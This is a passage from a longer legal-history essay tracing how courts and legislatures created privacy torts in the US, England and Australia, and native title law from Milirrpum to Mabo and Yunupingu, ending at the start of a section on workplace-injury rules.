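During the 1890s New York's lower courts granted several injunctions of the kind Warren and Brandeis wanted. One judge stopped a newspaper from printing a man's picture in a popularity contest. The cases that reached the states' highest courts concerned the dead, which let judges avoid deciding whether living people had a right to privacy. New York's Court of Appeals ruled in 1895 that a family could not prevent a statue of a dead relative, because any right of privacy had died with her. Michigan's supreme court refused in 1899 to stop a cigar maker from using a dead man's name and portrait.

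Then a living plaintiff, Abigail Roberson, sued because a milling company had printed her portrait, without asking her, on some 25,000 advertisements headed "Flour of the Family". The advertisements hung in shops, warehouses and saloons. She said that people who recognised her had jeered at her and that the shock had confined her to bed. She asked for $15,000 and an injunction. The lower courts let her suit proceed, but the New York Court of Appeals threw it out by four votes to three in *Roberson v. Rochester Folding Box Co* (1902).

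Chief Judge Parker found no precedent for her claim and no mention of a right of privacy in any of the great treatises. He showed that the courts in the English cases had each relied on property, contract or a breach of trust. He argued that if a person could stop the publication of a good likeness, the same principle would extend to a written description of someone's looks, a remark about their habits, and finally a spoken insult. The result would be a vast amount of litigation, some of it "bordering upon the absurd".

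Parker's best argument was that a legislature could forbid the use of people's pictures in advertising and go no further, whereas a court has to decide on a principle, which the next plaintiff is entitled to have applied to other kinds of cases.

Judge Gray, dissenting, proposed a principle that was fairly easy to limit. He thought people would have to put up with being photographed, but that a company that used the photograph for gain was taking something that belonged to the person in it. If Roberson's face had a value, "the value is hers exclusively". His principle would have decided her case without covering gossip or insults, and Parker's warnings are not much of an answer to it.

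The decision caused a public outcry. In 1903 the state legislature passed almost exactly the law Parker had sketched, letting people sue anyone who used their name, portrait or picture in trade without their consent.

Paolo Pavesich, an artist in Atlanta, had no such statute. He found his photograph in an advertisement in the *Atlanta Constitution*, beside one of a sickly, badly dressed man. According to the captions, the healthy man had bought life insurance and the other had not. Pavesich had no policy with the company, which had obtained the negative from his photographer. In *Pavesich v. New England Life Insurance Co* (1905), the Supreme Court of Georgia unanimously allowed him to sue, becoming the first state high court to recognise a privacy tort.

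Justice Cobb agreed with Parker about what the old cases had decided. He disagreed about what followed. If a claim is new in principle, Cobb wrote, a court can do nothing, but if it is new only "in instance", the court has a duty to apply the recognised principle to the new facts. Everything therefore depended on finding a principle broad enough, and he looked for one in the rights to personal security and liberty described by William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist. Liberty must include the freedom to choose between a public and a private life. As supporting evidence he listed older rules that made little sense unless the law already valued privacy:

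- Roman law punished a man for merely following a respectable woman in the street.
- English law punished eavesdroppers, and also "common scolds", who disturbed their neighbours' quiet.
- Courts restrained noisy businesses that did no damage to anyone's land.
- The constitutions of Georgia and the United States forbade unreasonable searches.

He answered Parker's fear of endless litigation by saying that the boundary of any right is hard to draw, and that judges and juries draw such boundaries every day. In his view, freedom of speech limited the new right but did not protect an advertisement, because it expressed no opinion. He thought that judges who refused a claim because it was new were unconsciously yielding to professional conservatism. He predicted that American lawyers would one day marvel at the *Roberson* decision, as they already did at a famous English judge who had sentenced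 women to death for witchcraft.

*Natural Law, Slavery, and the Right to Privacy Tort* (Allen, 2012) points out how unusual Cobb's opinion is. It begins from natural law, the idea that some rights exist whether or not any government has declared them, and ends by saying that a man whose picture is used to advertise insurance is like a slave. Cobb could derive a right of privacy from natural law but not the limits of that right, which he left to later courts. Less also depended on his decision than on Parker's, because the judges held that the false caption could be libellous too, so Pavesich would have kept his lawsuit even without a right of privacy.

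Both courts had read the same article and the same English cases. Neither had a binding precedent to overrule, so Georgia's decision extended existing law, though by a long way. In New York, *Roberson* became a precedent, and the 1903 statute removed most of the pressure to reconsider it. The statute gave New Yorkers a remedy two years before Georgians had one, but it was much narrower, and more than a century later New York still had no general privacy tort.

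### Four torts

The flood of lawsuits Parker predicted did not arrive, at least for the first fifty years. By 1940 judges had recognised the right in only twelve states, and New York and Utah had protected it by statute. Most of the early plaintiffs complained of advertisements, which Warren and Brandeis had barely considered. Cases about the disclosures that had worried them came later. In 1927 Kentucky's highest court ruled against a creditor who had put up a sign announcing that a Dr Morgan owed him $49.67 and did not keep his promises. In 1931 a California court allowed a reformed prostitute to sue over a film about her earlier life, including her trial for murder.

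Prosser turned this scattered material into doctrine. In his 1941 treatise, he covered privacy in a few pages among the miscellaneous topics near the end and sorted the cases into three groups. He added a fourth in lectures in 1953. In a 1960 article based on more than three hundred cases, he wrote that privacy was four separate torts with almost nothing in common except the name.

*Intrusion* is prying into someone's private affairs, for example by tapping their telephone or opening their letters. It is a wrong even if the intruder tells nobody. *Public disclosure* is publicising embarrassing private facts. *False light* is publicity that gives a false impression of a person without necessarily damaging their reputation, such as crediting them with opinions they do not hold. *Appropriation* is using someone's name or likeness for one's own advantage, as the flour and insurance companies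 did.

Prosser would sort cases into categories and, once a court adopted them, cite that court as authority for them. New Hampshire's supreme court adopted the four privacy torts in 1964, citing the treatise he had just published, and his 1967 casebook cited New Hampshire. By 1964 he could count thirty-one states and the District of Columbia where judges had accepted at least part of his scheme, and four more states that protected privacy by statute. He also wrote the four torts into the second Restatement, as he had done with strict liability, and the American Law Institute published that part in 1977.

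In his 1960 article, Prosser complained that courts had created the privacy torts without a plan and without much thought for the dangers, and he wondered where to "call a halt". Libel law had acquired safeguards for the press over centuries, including the defence of truth, but a plaintiff could avoid many of them by suing for invasion of privacy instead. Prosser's survey partly supports Parker's 1902 prediction that the right to privacy would spread beyond pictures.

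A few states went decades without recognising the right. In 1995 Elli Lake and Melissa Weber left their holiday film to be developed at a Wal-Mart in Dilworth, Minnesota. One picture showed them naked in a shower. The shop returned the film with a note saying it had not printed one or more pictures because of their "nature", but an employee had apparently printed that one, and copies were soon circulating in town. Two lower courts dismissed the women's suit because Minnesota had never recognised a right of privacy.

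In *Lake v. Wal-Mart Stores, Inc.* (1998), the Minnesota Supreme Court reinstated most of the suit. The court traced the right to privacy back through *Pavesich* to Warren and Brandeis and rejected the argument that only a legislature can create a new claim. It accepted intrusion, disclosure and appropriation but rejected false light, reasoning that it largely duplicated defamation without the protections for free speech. Richards and Solove point out that this was Prosser's own argument, although the court does not seem to have known it. Two justices dissented because they thought a society already so litigious did not need a new tort from its judges.

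That left North Dakota and Wyoming. Wyoming's supreme court recognised the tort of intrusion in *Howard v. Aspen Way Enterprises, Inc* (2017), where three customers who had leased computers alleged that the shop had secretly installed software that could switch on the webcam and record their keystrokes. The court adopted the Restatement's exact words for practical reasons, including that most states used them and that existing decisions could guide Wyoming's judges. A survey quoted in the judgment found only New York and Virginia openly refusing to recognise intrusion. Both states limit privacy claims to those covered by a statute on the commercial use of names and pictures.

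### Did Prosser freeze the law?

Richards and Solove think this success had a downside. Judges kept creating new kinds of privacy claim in the decades after 1890, but according to Richards and Solove they have created none since Prosser died in 1972. From several hundred cases, the two conclude that most courts simply copy the wording of the Restatement or Prosser's other works. Prosser also kept related claims out of his scheme, notably breach of confidence, which might have helped people whose bank or doctor passed on their information. Above all, he gave judges no general idea of what privacy is for, so they had nothing to reason from when a new problem fitted none of his four categories. Richards (2011), in *The Limits of Tort Privacy*, also criticizes Warren and Brandeis, whose tort was designed to stop the press from publishing embarrassing truths and works poorly for other problems.

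The categories fit some modern practices badly. A company might buy records of a person's shopping, travel and reading and sell the combined profile to advertisers. Each fact is trivial, so no single act of collection is likely to count as "highly offensive", which the Restatement requires for intrusion. If there are few buyers, the sale may not count as publicity either. Warren and Brandeis's broader principle might have covered this, though it is unclear whether judges would have used it that way.

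The First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech, may also have held privacy law back, alongside Prosser's classification. The U.S. Supreme Court began applying it to tort suits over publications in 1964. The court extended the rule to false light in 1967, and in 1975 it barred liability for publishing truthful information from public court records. Disclosure was the tort closest to what Warren and Brandeis had wanted, and the Constitution would have restricted it however it was classified. Intrusion does not depend on publication and has adapted better. The Restatement covers intrusion "physically or otherwise", and Wyoming's supreme court adopted that wording in a case about alleged spying through computers leased from a shop. It sent the claims back to the lower court without deciding whether the shop had intruded.

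The objection therefore seems right about the number of torts but overstated about their reach. But the fixed wording that helped the torts spread has also made it harder for courts to adapt when the problem changes.

### England's route through confidence

Among common-law countries, the legal right to privacy is, roughly speaking, an American invention. England, Canada, Australia and New Zealand had no such right for most of the twentieth century. The North Carolina Press Association's *Media Law Handbook* calls it a "uniquely American invention", which is too strong because Warren and Brandeis themselves cited a French law.

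The English position looked harshest in *Kaye v Robertson*, reported in 1991. Gorden Kaye, a television actor, was in hospital with severe head injuries when a reporter and a photographer from the *Sunday Sport* walked into his room, interviewed him and took pictures. Shortly afterwards he could not remember that they had been there. The Court of Appeal held that English law contained no right to privacy. It could only forbid the paper to claim that he had consented, because that claim was a damaging falsehood. The judges said that the result was unsatisfactory and that Parliament should deal with it.

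Parliament did so only indirectly, through the Human Rights Act 1998, which required British courts to act compatibly with the European Convention on Human Rights. The Convention protects both private life and freedom of expression. Even then, in *Wainwright v Home Office* (2003), the House of Lords declined to create a general privacy tort. Prison officers had failed to follow the proper procedure when they strip-searched a mother and son who were visiting a relative. Lord Hoffmann thought a general right was too vague for judges to invent and that the subject needed detailed legislation.

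Seven months later the same court gave the model Naomi Campbell damages against the publisher of the *Daily Mirror*. The paper had reported that she was attending Narcotics Anonymous and printed a photograph of her in the street outside a meeting. Her claim was for breach of confidence, an old action against people who disclose information entrusted to them. The photographer had promised her nothing, which was the problem Warren and Brandeis had raised in 1890. In *Campbell v MGN* (2004) the judges no longer required a relationship of trust. They asked whether the claimant had a reasonable expectation of privacy, and if so, whether the publisher's freedom of expression outweighed it. Lord Nicholls suggested "misuse of private information" as a better name for the action. Campbell won by three votes to two, but the five judges largely agreed on the approach.

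Warren and Brandeis had described judges stretching the law of confidence to its limit, and had urged them to admit what they were doing. The English courts kept stretching it, and eventually accepted in 2015 that misuse of private information is a tort. That tort protects information, but does little for someone whom an official wrongly strip-searches. The Wainwrights had to go to the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against the United Kingdom in 2006. Judges were only partly responsible for the English change. They refused to act in 1990, in *Kaye*, and acted in 2004, in *Campbell*, and the main legal difference between the two dates was a statute. Leder and Ferrali, two Australian lawyers, describe more than twenty years of case law since *Campbell*, including a 2026 judgment on claims by Prince Harry and six others against Associated Newspapers.

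Courts in New Zealand and Ontario were more direct. In *Hosking v Runting* (2004) New Zealand's Court of Appeal recognised a tort of publicising private facts, again by three to two. The broadcaster who had sued still lost, because the photographs only showed his infant twins in a public street. In *Jones v Tsige* (2012) a bank employee in Ontario had looked up the accounts of her partner's former wife at least 174 times. Ontario's Court of Appeal adopted Prosser's tort of intrusion and awarded $10,000. Prosser had settled on that category before banks kept such records on computers, but it fitted the case well.

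### Australia waits

For more than sixty years, Australian lawyers treated a case about a racecourse as ruling out a privacy tort. In the 1930s a man named Taylor, whose land overlooked Victoria Park in Sydney, let a radio station put up a platform there and broadcast the races. Attendance fell, and the racecourse company sued. In *Victoria Park Racing v Taylor* (1937) the High Court, Australia's highest, ruled against the company by three to two. The company had sued over lost ticket sales, not an intrusion into anyone's private life, but the Chief Justice remarked that no authority established a general right of privacy.

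In 2001 the High Court of Australia refused to stop the national broadcaster from showing film from cameras that trespassers had hidden in a Tasmanian possum abattoir. Several judges in the case, *Australian Broadcasting Corporation v Lenah Game Meats*, said that *Victoria Park* did not prevent the courts from developing a privacy tort in a suitable case, but these remarks were made in passing and were not binding.

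Few suitable cases followed. In 2003 a trial judge in Queensland awarded damages for invasion of privacy to a woman whom a man had stalked for years. In 2007 a judge in Victoria did the same for a rape victim whom the national broadcaster had identified on the radio. Both defendants appealed but settled before an appeal court could rule, so neither decision bound any other judge. In 2008, according to *Privacy in Australian law* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Victoria's Court of Appeal followed the English approach and allowed damages for distress in a claim for breach of confidence.

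In *Waller v Barrett* in 2024, another trial judge in Victoria awarded a woman $30,000 for the disclosure of her private information. Baker McKenzie's *The right to privacy* reports that the judge treated privacy as a separate value from confidence, which brought the state closer to Britain, Canada and New Zealand. She did not decide whether the claim belonged to tort law or to equity, the body of rules that breach of confidence comes from. The Human Rights Law Centre's *Victorian Court Recognises Invasion of Privacy as Actionable Right* welcomed the ruling but noted that higher courts still had to consider the question.

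By then Parliament was close to legislating. The Australian Law Reform Commission had spent years on the subject and produced a detailed design for a statutory tort in 2014. Parliament passed a version of it in November 2024. *Statutory tort for serious invasions of privacy comes into force* (Considine, Kallenbach and colleagues, 2025) describes two ways of committing the tort, intruding upon a person's seclusion and misusing information about them. These resemble the intrusion tort in the second Restatement and England's misuse of private information, so Parliament borrowed much of what foreign judges had worked out.

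Astris Law, an Australian firm, lists five things a plaintiff must prove: that their privacy was invaded, that they could reasonably expect privacy in the circumstances, that the defendant acted intentionally or recklessly, that the invasion was serious, and that the public interest in their privacy outweighs any competing public interest. Carelessness is not enough, and the plaintiff need not prove damage. Another firm, Bennett & Philp, gives the maximum award as $478,550 or the ceiling for defamation, whichever is higher. Judges rarely set such a figure when they create a tort. Parliament also fixed a date, 10 June 2025, after which everyone in the country could sue, which judges could not have done.

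The first published judgment came within four months. The property group Kurraba and a Mr Smith accused a man named Williams of a "campaign of extortion" (quoted in Thomson Geer, *Privacy law in action*, 2025) that included putting Smith's wedding photographs online. On 7 October 2025 Judge Judith Gibson of the New South Wales District Court granted an urgent injunction. It barred Williams from publishing anything that identified Smith, the company or its development, and from encouraging others to do so (Colin Biggers & Paisley, 2025).

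The judge found a serious question to be tried on Smith's privacy claim. Her reason, according to Leder, Austin and colleagues, was that people intend wedding photographs to be "as private as possible". This meant Smith had an arguable case, but the court had yet to decide whether Williams had committed the tort. The judge said little about the allegations because repeating them could add to the harm, and she left open how far a final order could go. Bennett & Philp expect plaintiffs to start using the tort in disputes that used to be about defamation alone. Prosser had worried about this in 1960.

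## Native title: from Milirrpum to Mabo

For more than a century, Australian courts assumed that the land had no owners when Britain took over the country. In their view, the Crown (the monarch as the legal embodiment of government) therefore gained ownership of all the land along with the right to govern. In *Mabo v Queensland (No 2)* (1992), six of the High Court of Australia's seven judges rejected that assumption and recognised native title, the rights in land that come from Indigenous peoples' own laws and customs.

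The car and the camera prompted other changes in doctrine, but this one arose from a land claim against a government, which raised the uncomfortable question of how that government had acquired the land. The case is therefore a poor guide to how courts respond to a new technology. It is more useful on the narrower question of when a court may overturn a rule that everybody has relied on, which one of the judges discussed at length.

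### A country without owners

Under English law, according to Blackstone, a conquered or surrendered country kept its own laws until the new ruler changed them, while settlers in an uninhabited country brought English law with them. Australia had inhabitants, but colonial judges classed it as uninhabited on the theory that its people were too primitive to have laws. The usual label for such a place is *terra nullius*, land belonging to no one.

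In 1847 the Supreme Court of New South Wales held that the colony's unsold land had belonged to the Crown since 1788, because there was "no other proprietor". The best-known statement of the theory came in *Cooper v Stuart* (1889), decided by the Privy Council in London, which heard final appeals from the colonies. The dispute was over whether an English rule limiting conditions in land grants had applied in the colony to a grant made in 1823. Lord Watson reasoned that English law had arrived with the settlers because New South Wales had been "practically unoccupied, without settled inhabitants or settled law". No Aboriginal person was a party, and nobody argued their side.

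The scheme treated conquered peoples better than "settled" ones. English judges had accepted in the seventeenth century that the Irish and the Welsh could keep their land after conquest without a new grant from the king. In 1921 the Privy Council recognised communal land rights in Lagos, which its ruler had ceded to Britain. The Aboriginal peoples had not ceded their land and were not legally classed as conquered, so they had no recognised rights to it.

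Ignorance can explain this only at first. In 1841 James Stephen, the senior official at the Colonial Office in London, noted that tribes in South Australia had "proprietary rights in the Soil", in clearly defined areas. Governments still kept granting the land to settlers.

### The Gove case

In 1968 the Australian federal government agreed to lease land on the Gove Peninsula in the Northern Territory to Nabalco, which wanted to mine bauxite there. The Yolngu clans who lived on the peninsula sued. Justice Richard Blackburn of the Territory's Supreme Court heard the case, *Milirrpum v Nabalco*, over fifty days in 1970.

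*50 years after the Gove land rights judgment* (Neate, 2021) describes Blackburn's generous approach to evidence. The clans had no written records, so witnesses testified to what their fathers had told them about which land was whose. The Commonwealth objected that this was hearsay, but Blackburn admitted it, along with the opinions of two anthropologists, because he thought the rules of evidence should be applied "rationally, not mechanically".

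In April 1971, he ruled against the clans on almost everything else. He was not persuaded that their ancestors had held the same areas in 1788, which was enough to decide the case, but he went on to the larger questions. He found that the clans had a "subtle and elaborate" social order, and that he had to recognise it as a system of law. He did not think it gave them property, and wrote that it was easier to say that the clan belonged to the land than that the land belonged to the clan. In his view, property generally implies the right to use a thing, to keep others out and to dispose of it. He found that individual members used the land rather than the clan as such. He could not see a clear right to exclude outsiders, and the clans themselves said they could not sell.

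Finally, Blackburn held that native title had never been part of the law anywhere in Australia. His finding about Yolngu law contradicted Lord Watson's remark about a country without settled law. He avoided the contradiction by treating the class of a colony as a question of law, so evidence about Aboriginal society could not change the answer.

Blackburn was a trial judge bound by the Privy Council, and it is hard to see what else he could have done with *Cooper v Stuart*. He accepted that a trial court could sometimes found a new doctrine, but said this claim had to fail "for want of authority". Precedent constrained his reasoning on property less. A person can own something without being able to sell it, and in 1992 Justice Gerard Brennan thought it wrong to deny the community's ownership on the ground that it could not sell its land.

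The clans did not appeal. According to Nettheim, the Labor Party promised to recognise land rights in the Territory, won the 1972 election and set up an inquiry under Edward Woodward, who had been the clans' barrister. The next government, formed by Labor's opponents, carried the resulting Aboriginal Land Rights (Northern Territory) Act through Parliament in 1976. Neate reports that Blackburn himself had pressed for legislation to overcome his decision. The Parliamentary Education Office's *Gove Land Rights Case* records that the Yolngu received rights to their land in 1978, although the mine went ahead.

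So Parliament provided a remedy sixteen years before the courts did, but only in one territory. Most states passed their own land rights statutes, and each parliament chose what to grant Indigenous people. The common law remained as Blackburn had stated it. Baxi (2023), in an essay evidently older than its online publication, found it deeply ironic that the first attempt to establish Aboriginal land rights in court would also be remembered as the last.

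### Ten years of litigation over nine square kilometres

The Murray Islands lie at the eastern end of the Torres Strait, between Australia and New Guinea, and cover about nine square kilometres. The Meriam people lived in villages along the shore and cultivated gardens inland. Queensland annexed the islands in 1879. Three years later a visiting captain reported that the land was divided into small properties, handed down from father to son, which the owners "absolutely refuse to sell". Queensland reserved the islands for their inhabitants and mostly left them alone.

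Eddie Koiki Mabo and four other islanders sued Queensland on 20 May 1982, according to HURIGHTS OSAKA's *Australia* (1992). They began in the High Court, which sent the case to a Queensland judge to find the facts.

Meanwhile, the Queensland Parliament tried to end the lawsuit. Its Queensland Coast Islands Declaratory Act 1985 was meant to wipe out any native rights in the islands without compensation, retrospectively from the day of annexation. In *Mabo v Queensland (No 1)* (1988), the High Court struck the statute down by four votes to three. The majority assumed for the sake of argument that the islanders had traditional rights. On that assumption, the state had taken property from one racial group while leaving everybody else's alone. That conflicted with the federal Racial Discrimination Act 1975, which prevailed because federal law overrides conflicting state law in Australia.

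That vote could easily have gone the other way, and the outcome depended on a federal statute only thirteen years old. Without the statute, Queensland would have won before any court had decided whether native title existed.

The Queensland judge, Justice Moynihan, delivered mixed findings in November 1990. He found that the islanders had a strong sense of who was entitled to which plot, but he thought they had settled land disputes by doing whatever kept the peace rather than by following fixed rules. During the High Court hearing in May 1991, the plaintiffs therefore shifted to a claim on behalf of the Meriam people as a whole. Mabo no longer pressed a claim of his own, and he died in January 1992, less than five months before the judgment.

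The court could have ruled narrowly by distinguishing the Meriam, who were settled gardeners, from the mainland peoples whom earlier courts had regarded as wanderers. Brennan refused because this would have meant asking whether the Meriam stood higher "in the scale of social organization" than the mainland peoples, and he thought that ranking peoples on such a scale was itself unjust. He chose instead to overrule the earlier cases for the whole country.

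The change therefore came without the gradual build-up of exceptions that preceded *MacPherson*, because almost nobody had sued. Justices William Deane and Mary Gaudron identified *Milirrpum* as the only reported Australian decision on the merits of an Aboriginal claim to particular traditional land. They found that Aboriginal rights had not been directly at issue in any of the four most important older authorities, including *Cooper v Stuart*, and that the reasoning in those cases amounted to "little more than bare assertion". The remarks were probably all *obiter*, but the two judges called their authority formidable because property lawyers had relied on them for 150 years.

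### The skeleton of principle

Lawyers outside property law cite the case for the test in Brennan's judgment, which two other judges joined. Brennan wrote that the High Court could not adopt a rule merely because it was just, if doing so would "fracture the skeleton of principle" that gives the law its shape and consistency. Within that limit, no precedent deserves unquestioning obedience if its rule seriously offends contemporary values of justice and human rights, especially equality before the law. When a rule does offend them, a court must consider whether the rule is an essential doctrine of the legal system and whether overturning it would cause disturbance out of proportion to the benefit.

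He could test this on Queensland's argument. The state reasoned that Britain gained sovereignty over the islands, that English land law came with it, that under that law all land is ultimately held from the Crown, and that the Crown therefore owned the islands outright.

Brennan accepted every step but the last. The doctrine of tenure, under which landholders hold from the Crown, was part of the skeleton, and every freehold title in Australia depended on it. But tenure requires only that the Crown have radical title, which lets it grant land to people or take land for its own use. The Crown need not own land that somebody else already occupies, so it could have radical title to the Murray Islands while the Meriam kept the land. This distinction let Brennan reject Crown ownership of occupied land and leave tenure untouched.

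Brennan limited the disturbance by making native title easy to lose. A valid grant of freehold or a lease extinguished native title over the same land, as did building a road, railway or post office on it. Native title also ended if a clan lost its connection with its country, once "the tide of history" had washed away the real observance of its traditions. The judges held, four to three, that governments owed no compensation for extinguishing native title, subject to the 1975 statute. Deane, Gaudron and Justice John Toohey would have allowed claims for damages within the time limits for suing.

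Homeowners and farmers with freehold land were therefore safe, which made the second half of Brennan's test easy to satisfy. That half would be harder to satisfy in an injury case, where companies and their insurers have relied on the old rule.

The first half of the test is also less firm than it sounds. Brennan admitted that nobody can say in advance which cases express a skeletal principle. Stephen, the chief justice who decided the 1847 case, would surely have counted Crown ownership of the colony's land as one. The test gives judges a way to explain a reversal, and perhaps a warning against reversing too much at once, but it does not predict which rules courts will overturn.

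Justice Daryl Dawson, the only dissenter, argued that native rights survived annexation only if the Crown accepted them, which it could do simply by leaving people in undisturbed possession as of right. From the instructions to governors, the land statutes and the history of the reserves, he concluded that the government had always treated the land as its own. On this view, the Meriam lived on Murray Island by permission. He wrote that there might not be "a great deal to be proud of" in this history, but that a new attitude to it did not change the law. Policy was a matter for governments, and responsibility for any land rights for the islanders lay with the legislature.

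Dawson's history is hard to fault, and the majority did not show that colonial governments respected native title. They disagreed with him about what followed from that. Brennan reasoned that a government does not abolish a right by disregarding it, and that people who were British subjects from the day of annexation were entitled to have the common law protect their land. Toohey added that if rights vanished at annexation until the Crown accepted them, every islander immediately became a trespasser. Queensland's own lawyer conceded that the Meriam could lawfully have been driven into the sea if one section of an old land statute had applied to them.

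Dawson's advice to leave the matter to legislators was weaker here than in most cases, because the Queensland Parliament had already legislated in 1985 to abolish the claim.

The argument that failed in 1971 succeeded in 1992 because the surrounding law had changed, not the facts about Aboriginal society, which Blackburn had set out well. The Supreme Court of Canada had taken a similar claim seriously in 1973. In 1975 Parliament outlawed racial discrimination, and the International Court of Justice rejected the idea that territory inhabited by organised tribes was *terra nullius*. The High Court was also no longer bound by the Privy Council, so unlike Blackburn it could correct Lord Watson.

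### What the judges left open

In *Mabo*, the High Court declared that the Meriam were entitled to nearly all the land of the Murray Islands. For the rest of the country, it settled only that native title could exist. Someone still had to work out, parcel by parcel, where it had survived, who held it, which grants had extinguished it and who would pay. After a reversal in product liability, the next injured customer can sue under the new rule, but the next native title claimants also had to go through an inquiry into two centuries of land records and family history.

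Governments' more immediate worry was that any land grant made since 1975 that ignored native title might be invalid under the Racial Discrimination Act, as Queensland's statute had been. The federal Parliament responded with the Native Title Act 1993, which validated the doubtful grants in return for compensation, created a tribunal, and gave native title claimants a right to negotiate over new mining. According to Founding Docs, a site that publishes Australia's constitutional documents, the Act also set up a process for claiming traditional rights to unalienated land. Western Australia tried to replace native title with a weaker statutory right, but the High Court struck down that statute in 1995.

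The next dispute was over pastoral leases, which let graziers run stock on government land and covered about two-fifths of the continent. Brennan had listed leases among the grants that extinguish native title. In *Wik Peoples v Queensland* (1996), the High Court held by four to three that a pastoral lease did not necessarily extinguish native title, because it did not give the grazier exclusive possession. Britain's colonial secretary had taken a similar view in 1848, when he wrote that such leases were not intended to stop Aboriginal people hunting on the land. Brennan, by then Chief Justice, dissented. Under the ruling, the grazier's rights prevailed where they conflicted with native title.

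Farmers and miners were alarmed, and John Howard's government responded with a ten-point plan. After a very long Senate debate, Parliament amended the Act in 1998. The amendments listed types of lease that had extinguished native title, made it harder to register a claim, and cut back the right to negotiate on pastoral land. They also allowed claimants, companies and governments to register binding agreements about land use, so many of them have avoided a trial.

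The Yorta Yorta people, whose country lies along the Murray River in the south-east, then lost their claim to the "tide of history". The trial judge relied heavily on the memoirs of a nineteenth-century squatter and decided that the Yorta Yorta had abandoned their traditions before the end of that century. In 2002 the High Court upheld the decision by five to two, holding that claimants had to show that their society had continued to observe its laws substantially without interruption since Britain took sovereignty. The main judgment drew this requirement largely from the wording of the Native Title Act, so courts now started from Parliament's definition of a right that judges had created ten years earlier.

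One perverse result is that the groups that suffered most have the weakest claims, because settlers reached the south-east early and drove people off their land. In 1971 the Yolngu had also failed to prove continuity back to the start of colonisation.

The Yolngu came back to court over the same peninsula. Galarrwuy Yunupingu had interpreted for the clans in front of Blackburn as a young man. Decades later he claimed compensation for the Gumatj clan because the Commonwealth had taken or granted away interests in its land between 1939 and 1969. Australia's Constitution allows the Commonwealth to acquire property only on "just terms", and Deane and Gaudron had said in 1992 that extinguishing native title by federal legislation would call for just terms. Yunupingu died in 2023. In March 2025, the High Court of Australia held in *Commonwealth of Australia v Yunupingu* (2025) that the guarantee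 covers the territories, and that extinguishing native title by an inconsistent grant was an acquisition of property. AGS's *Legal briefing no. 131* (2025), by the federal government's own lawyers, describes the court as unanimous on both points.

The liability could be large. Fellows and Mills, in *‘Just terms’, native title and the territories*, a note for members of Parliament, think it may reach back to the early 1900s. But it falls almost entirely on the Commonwealth. Although state governments did most of the extinguishing before 1975, Allens' *High Court rules on Commonwealth liability for native title acquisitions* (2025) points out that state constitutions do not guarantee just terms. More than half a century after the clans first sued, the High Court left the Federal Court to decide how much the Gumatj should get and exactly who should get it.

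### Canada and New Zealand

Canada started earlier and has gone further. The Nisga'a of British Columbia narrowly lost *Calder* in 1973. Six of the seven Supreme Court judges accepted that Aboriginal title could exist at common law without a Crown grant. Three of those six thought the Nisga'a still had it, and three thought colonial governments had extinguished it. The seventh judge decided against the Nisga'a on a procedural point. Two years earlier, Blackburn had relied on the lower court's decision in the same case. The federal government began negotiating land claims within months of the Supreme Court's decision. In 1982 a new constitution protected Aboriginal and treaty rights, so legislatures could no longer extinguish them by ordinary statute.

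Progress was still slow. In *Delgamuukw* (1997) the Supreme Court held that Aboriginal title is a right to the land itself, and that trial judges must give proper weight to oral history. It ordered a new trial, which never took place. The court first declared that a particular people held title to a particular area in 2014, in *Tsilhqot'in Nation*, a case that had taken 339 days at trial. The area was about 1,750 square kilometres of British Columbia.

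Most of that land was publicly owned forest, whereas the Cowichan Tribes claimed land in Richmond, a suburb of Vancouver, with warehouses and homes on it. In August 2025, after a trial of more than 500 days, Justice Barbara Young of the Supreme Court of British Columbia declared that they held Aboriginal title to roughly 800 acres. She held that most of the city's and the federal government's titles there were invalid, but suspended that part of her order for eighteen months. The Cowichan had not asked her to cancel private owners' titles, but she found that the original grants of the land to private buyers had unjustifiably infringed Aboriginal title and that the province must negotiate over them. The province, the federal government and the city all appealed, and until a higher court rules, other trial judges are free to disagree with her.

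Under *Mabo*, the first freehold grant would have extinguished native title and defeated the claim. Brennan's rule spared Australia this kind of dispute, but the people whose land governments had already granted away bore the loss.

In New Zealand, the courts and Parliament came into conflict over Māori claims to the foreshore and seabed. Eight tribes from the top of the South Island wanted the Māori Land Court to decide whether they had customary ownership of these areas in the Marlborough Sounds. In *Ngati Apa* (2003), the Court of Appeal unanimously overruled a 1963 precedent that stood in their way. It decided only that the tribes could bring their claim, not whether the claim would succeed.

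The New Zealand government announced within days that it would legislate. Thousands marched on Parliament in protest, but in November 2004 Parliament passed the Foreshore and Seabed Act, which vested the land in the Crown. Queensland had tried much the same in 1985 and failed because a federal law overrode its own. New Zealand has no higher law of that kind, so its judges could not strike down the statute.

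Parliament repealed the Act in 2011 and let Māori groups claim a limited customary title to the coast if they had used and occupied it exclusively since 1840. After the courts interpreted that test more broadly than the government wanted, Parliament tightened it in October 2025.

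## Workplace injuries: a reversal made by statute

Judges also made the rules on workplace accidents, but here legislatures replaced them. In nineteenth-century Britain and America, an injured worker had to prove that the employer had been careless and then overcome three defences, which Prosser called the "unholy trinity". Between 1897 and 1948, Britain and every American state adopted workers' compensation, which pays injured workers whether or not anyone was at fault.

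### A load of mutton and a railway switch

In May 1835 a Lincolnshire butcher named Thomas Fowler sent his servant Charles Priestley out with a van full of mutton. The horses at first refused to pull it, and the driver told Fowler he should be ashamed of sending out such a dangerous load. That night the front axle gave way and about 200 kilograms of meat fell on Priestley, breaking his thigh and dislocating his shoulder. He lay at an inn for nineteen weeks, and his father paid the £50 bill. A jury awarded Priestley £100.

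In *Priestley v Fowler* (1837) the Court of Exchequer set aside the award. Lord Abinger, who decided *Winterbottom* five years later, found no precedent for a servant suing his master and so felt free to consider the consequences. He reasoned that if Fowler had to pay, a master would also be liable when a chambermaid put a footman into a damp bed, and that the principle would carry the courts "to an alarming extent". He added that a servant could always refuse a dangerous task, and that Priestley probably knew better than Fowler whether the van was overloaded.

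Under the fellow-servant rule, which the English called common employment, an employer is not liable to one employee for the carelessness of another. Lawyers usually trace the rule to *Priestley v. Fowler*, but Stein (2003), in *Priestley v. Fowler (1837) and the Emerging Tort of Negligence*, argues that the case did not create it. Nobody at the trial blamed another servant, and the court decided only that Fowler owed Priestley no duty of the kind he claimed. On Stein's account, English judges created the rule in 1850, after a railway labourer died in a collision between two of his employer's carriages. They based it largely on Abinger's passing remarks in *Priestley*, and the House of Lords confirmed it in 1858.

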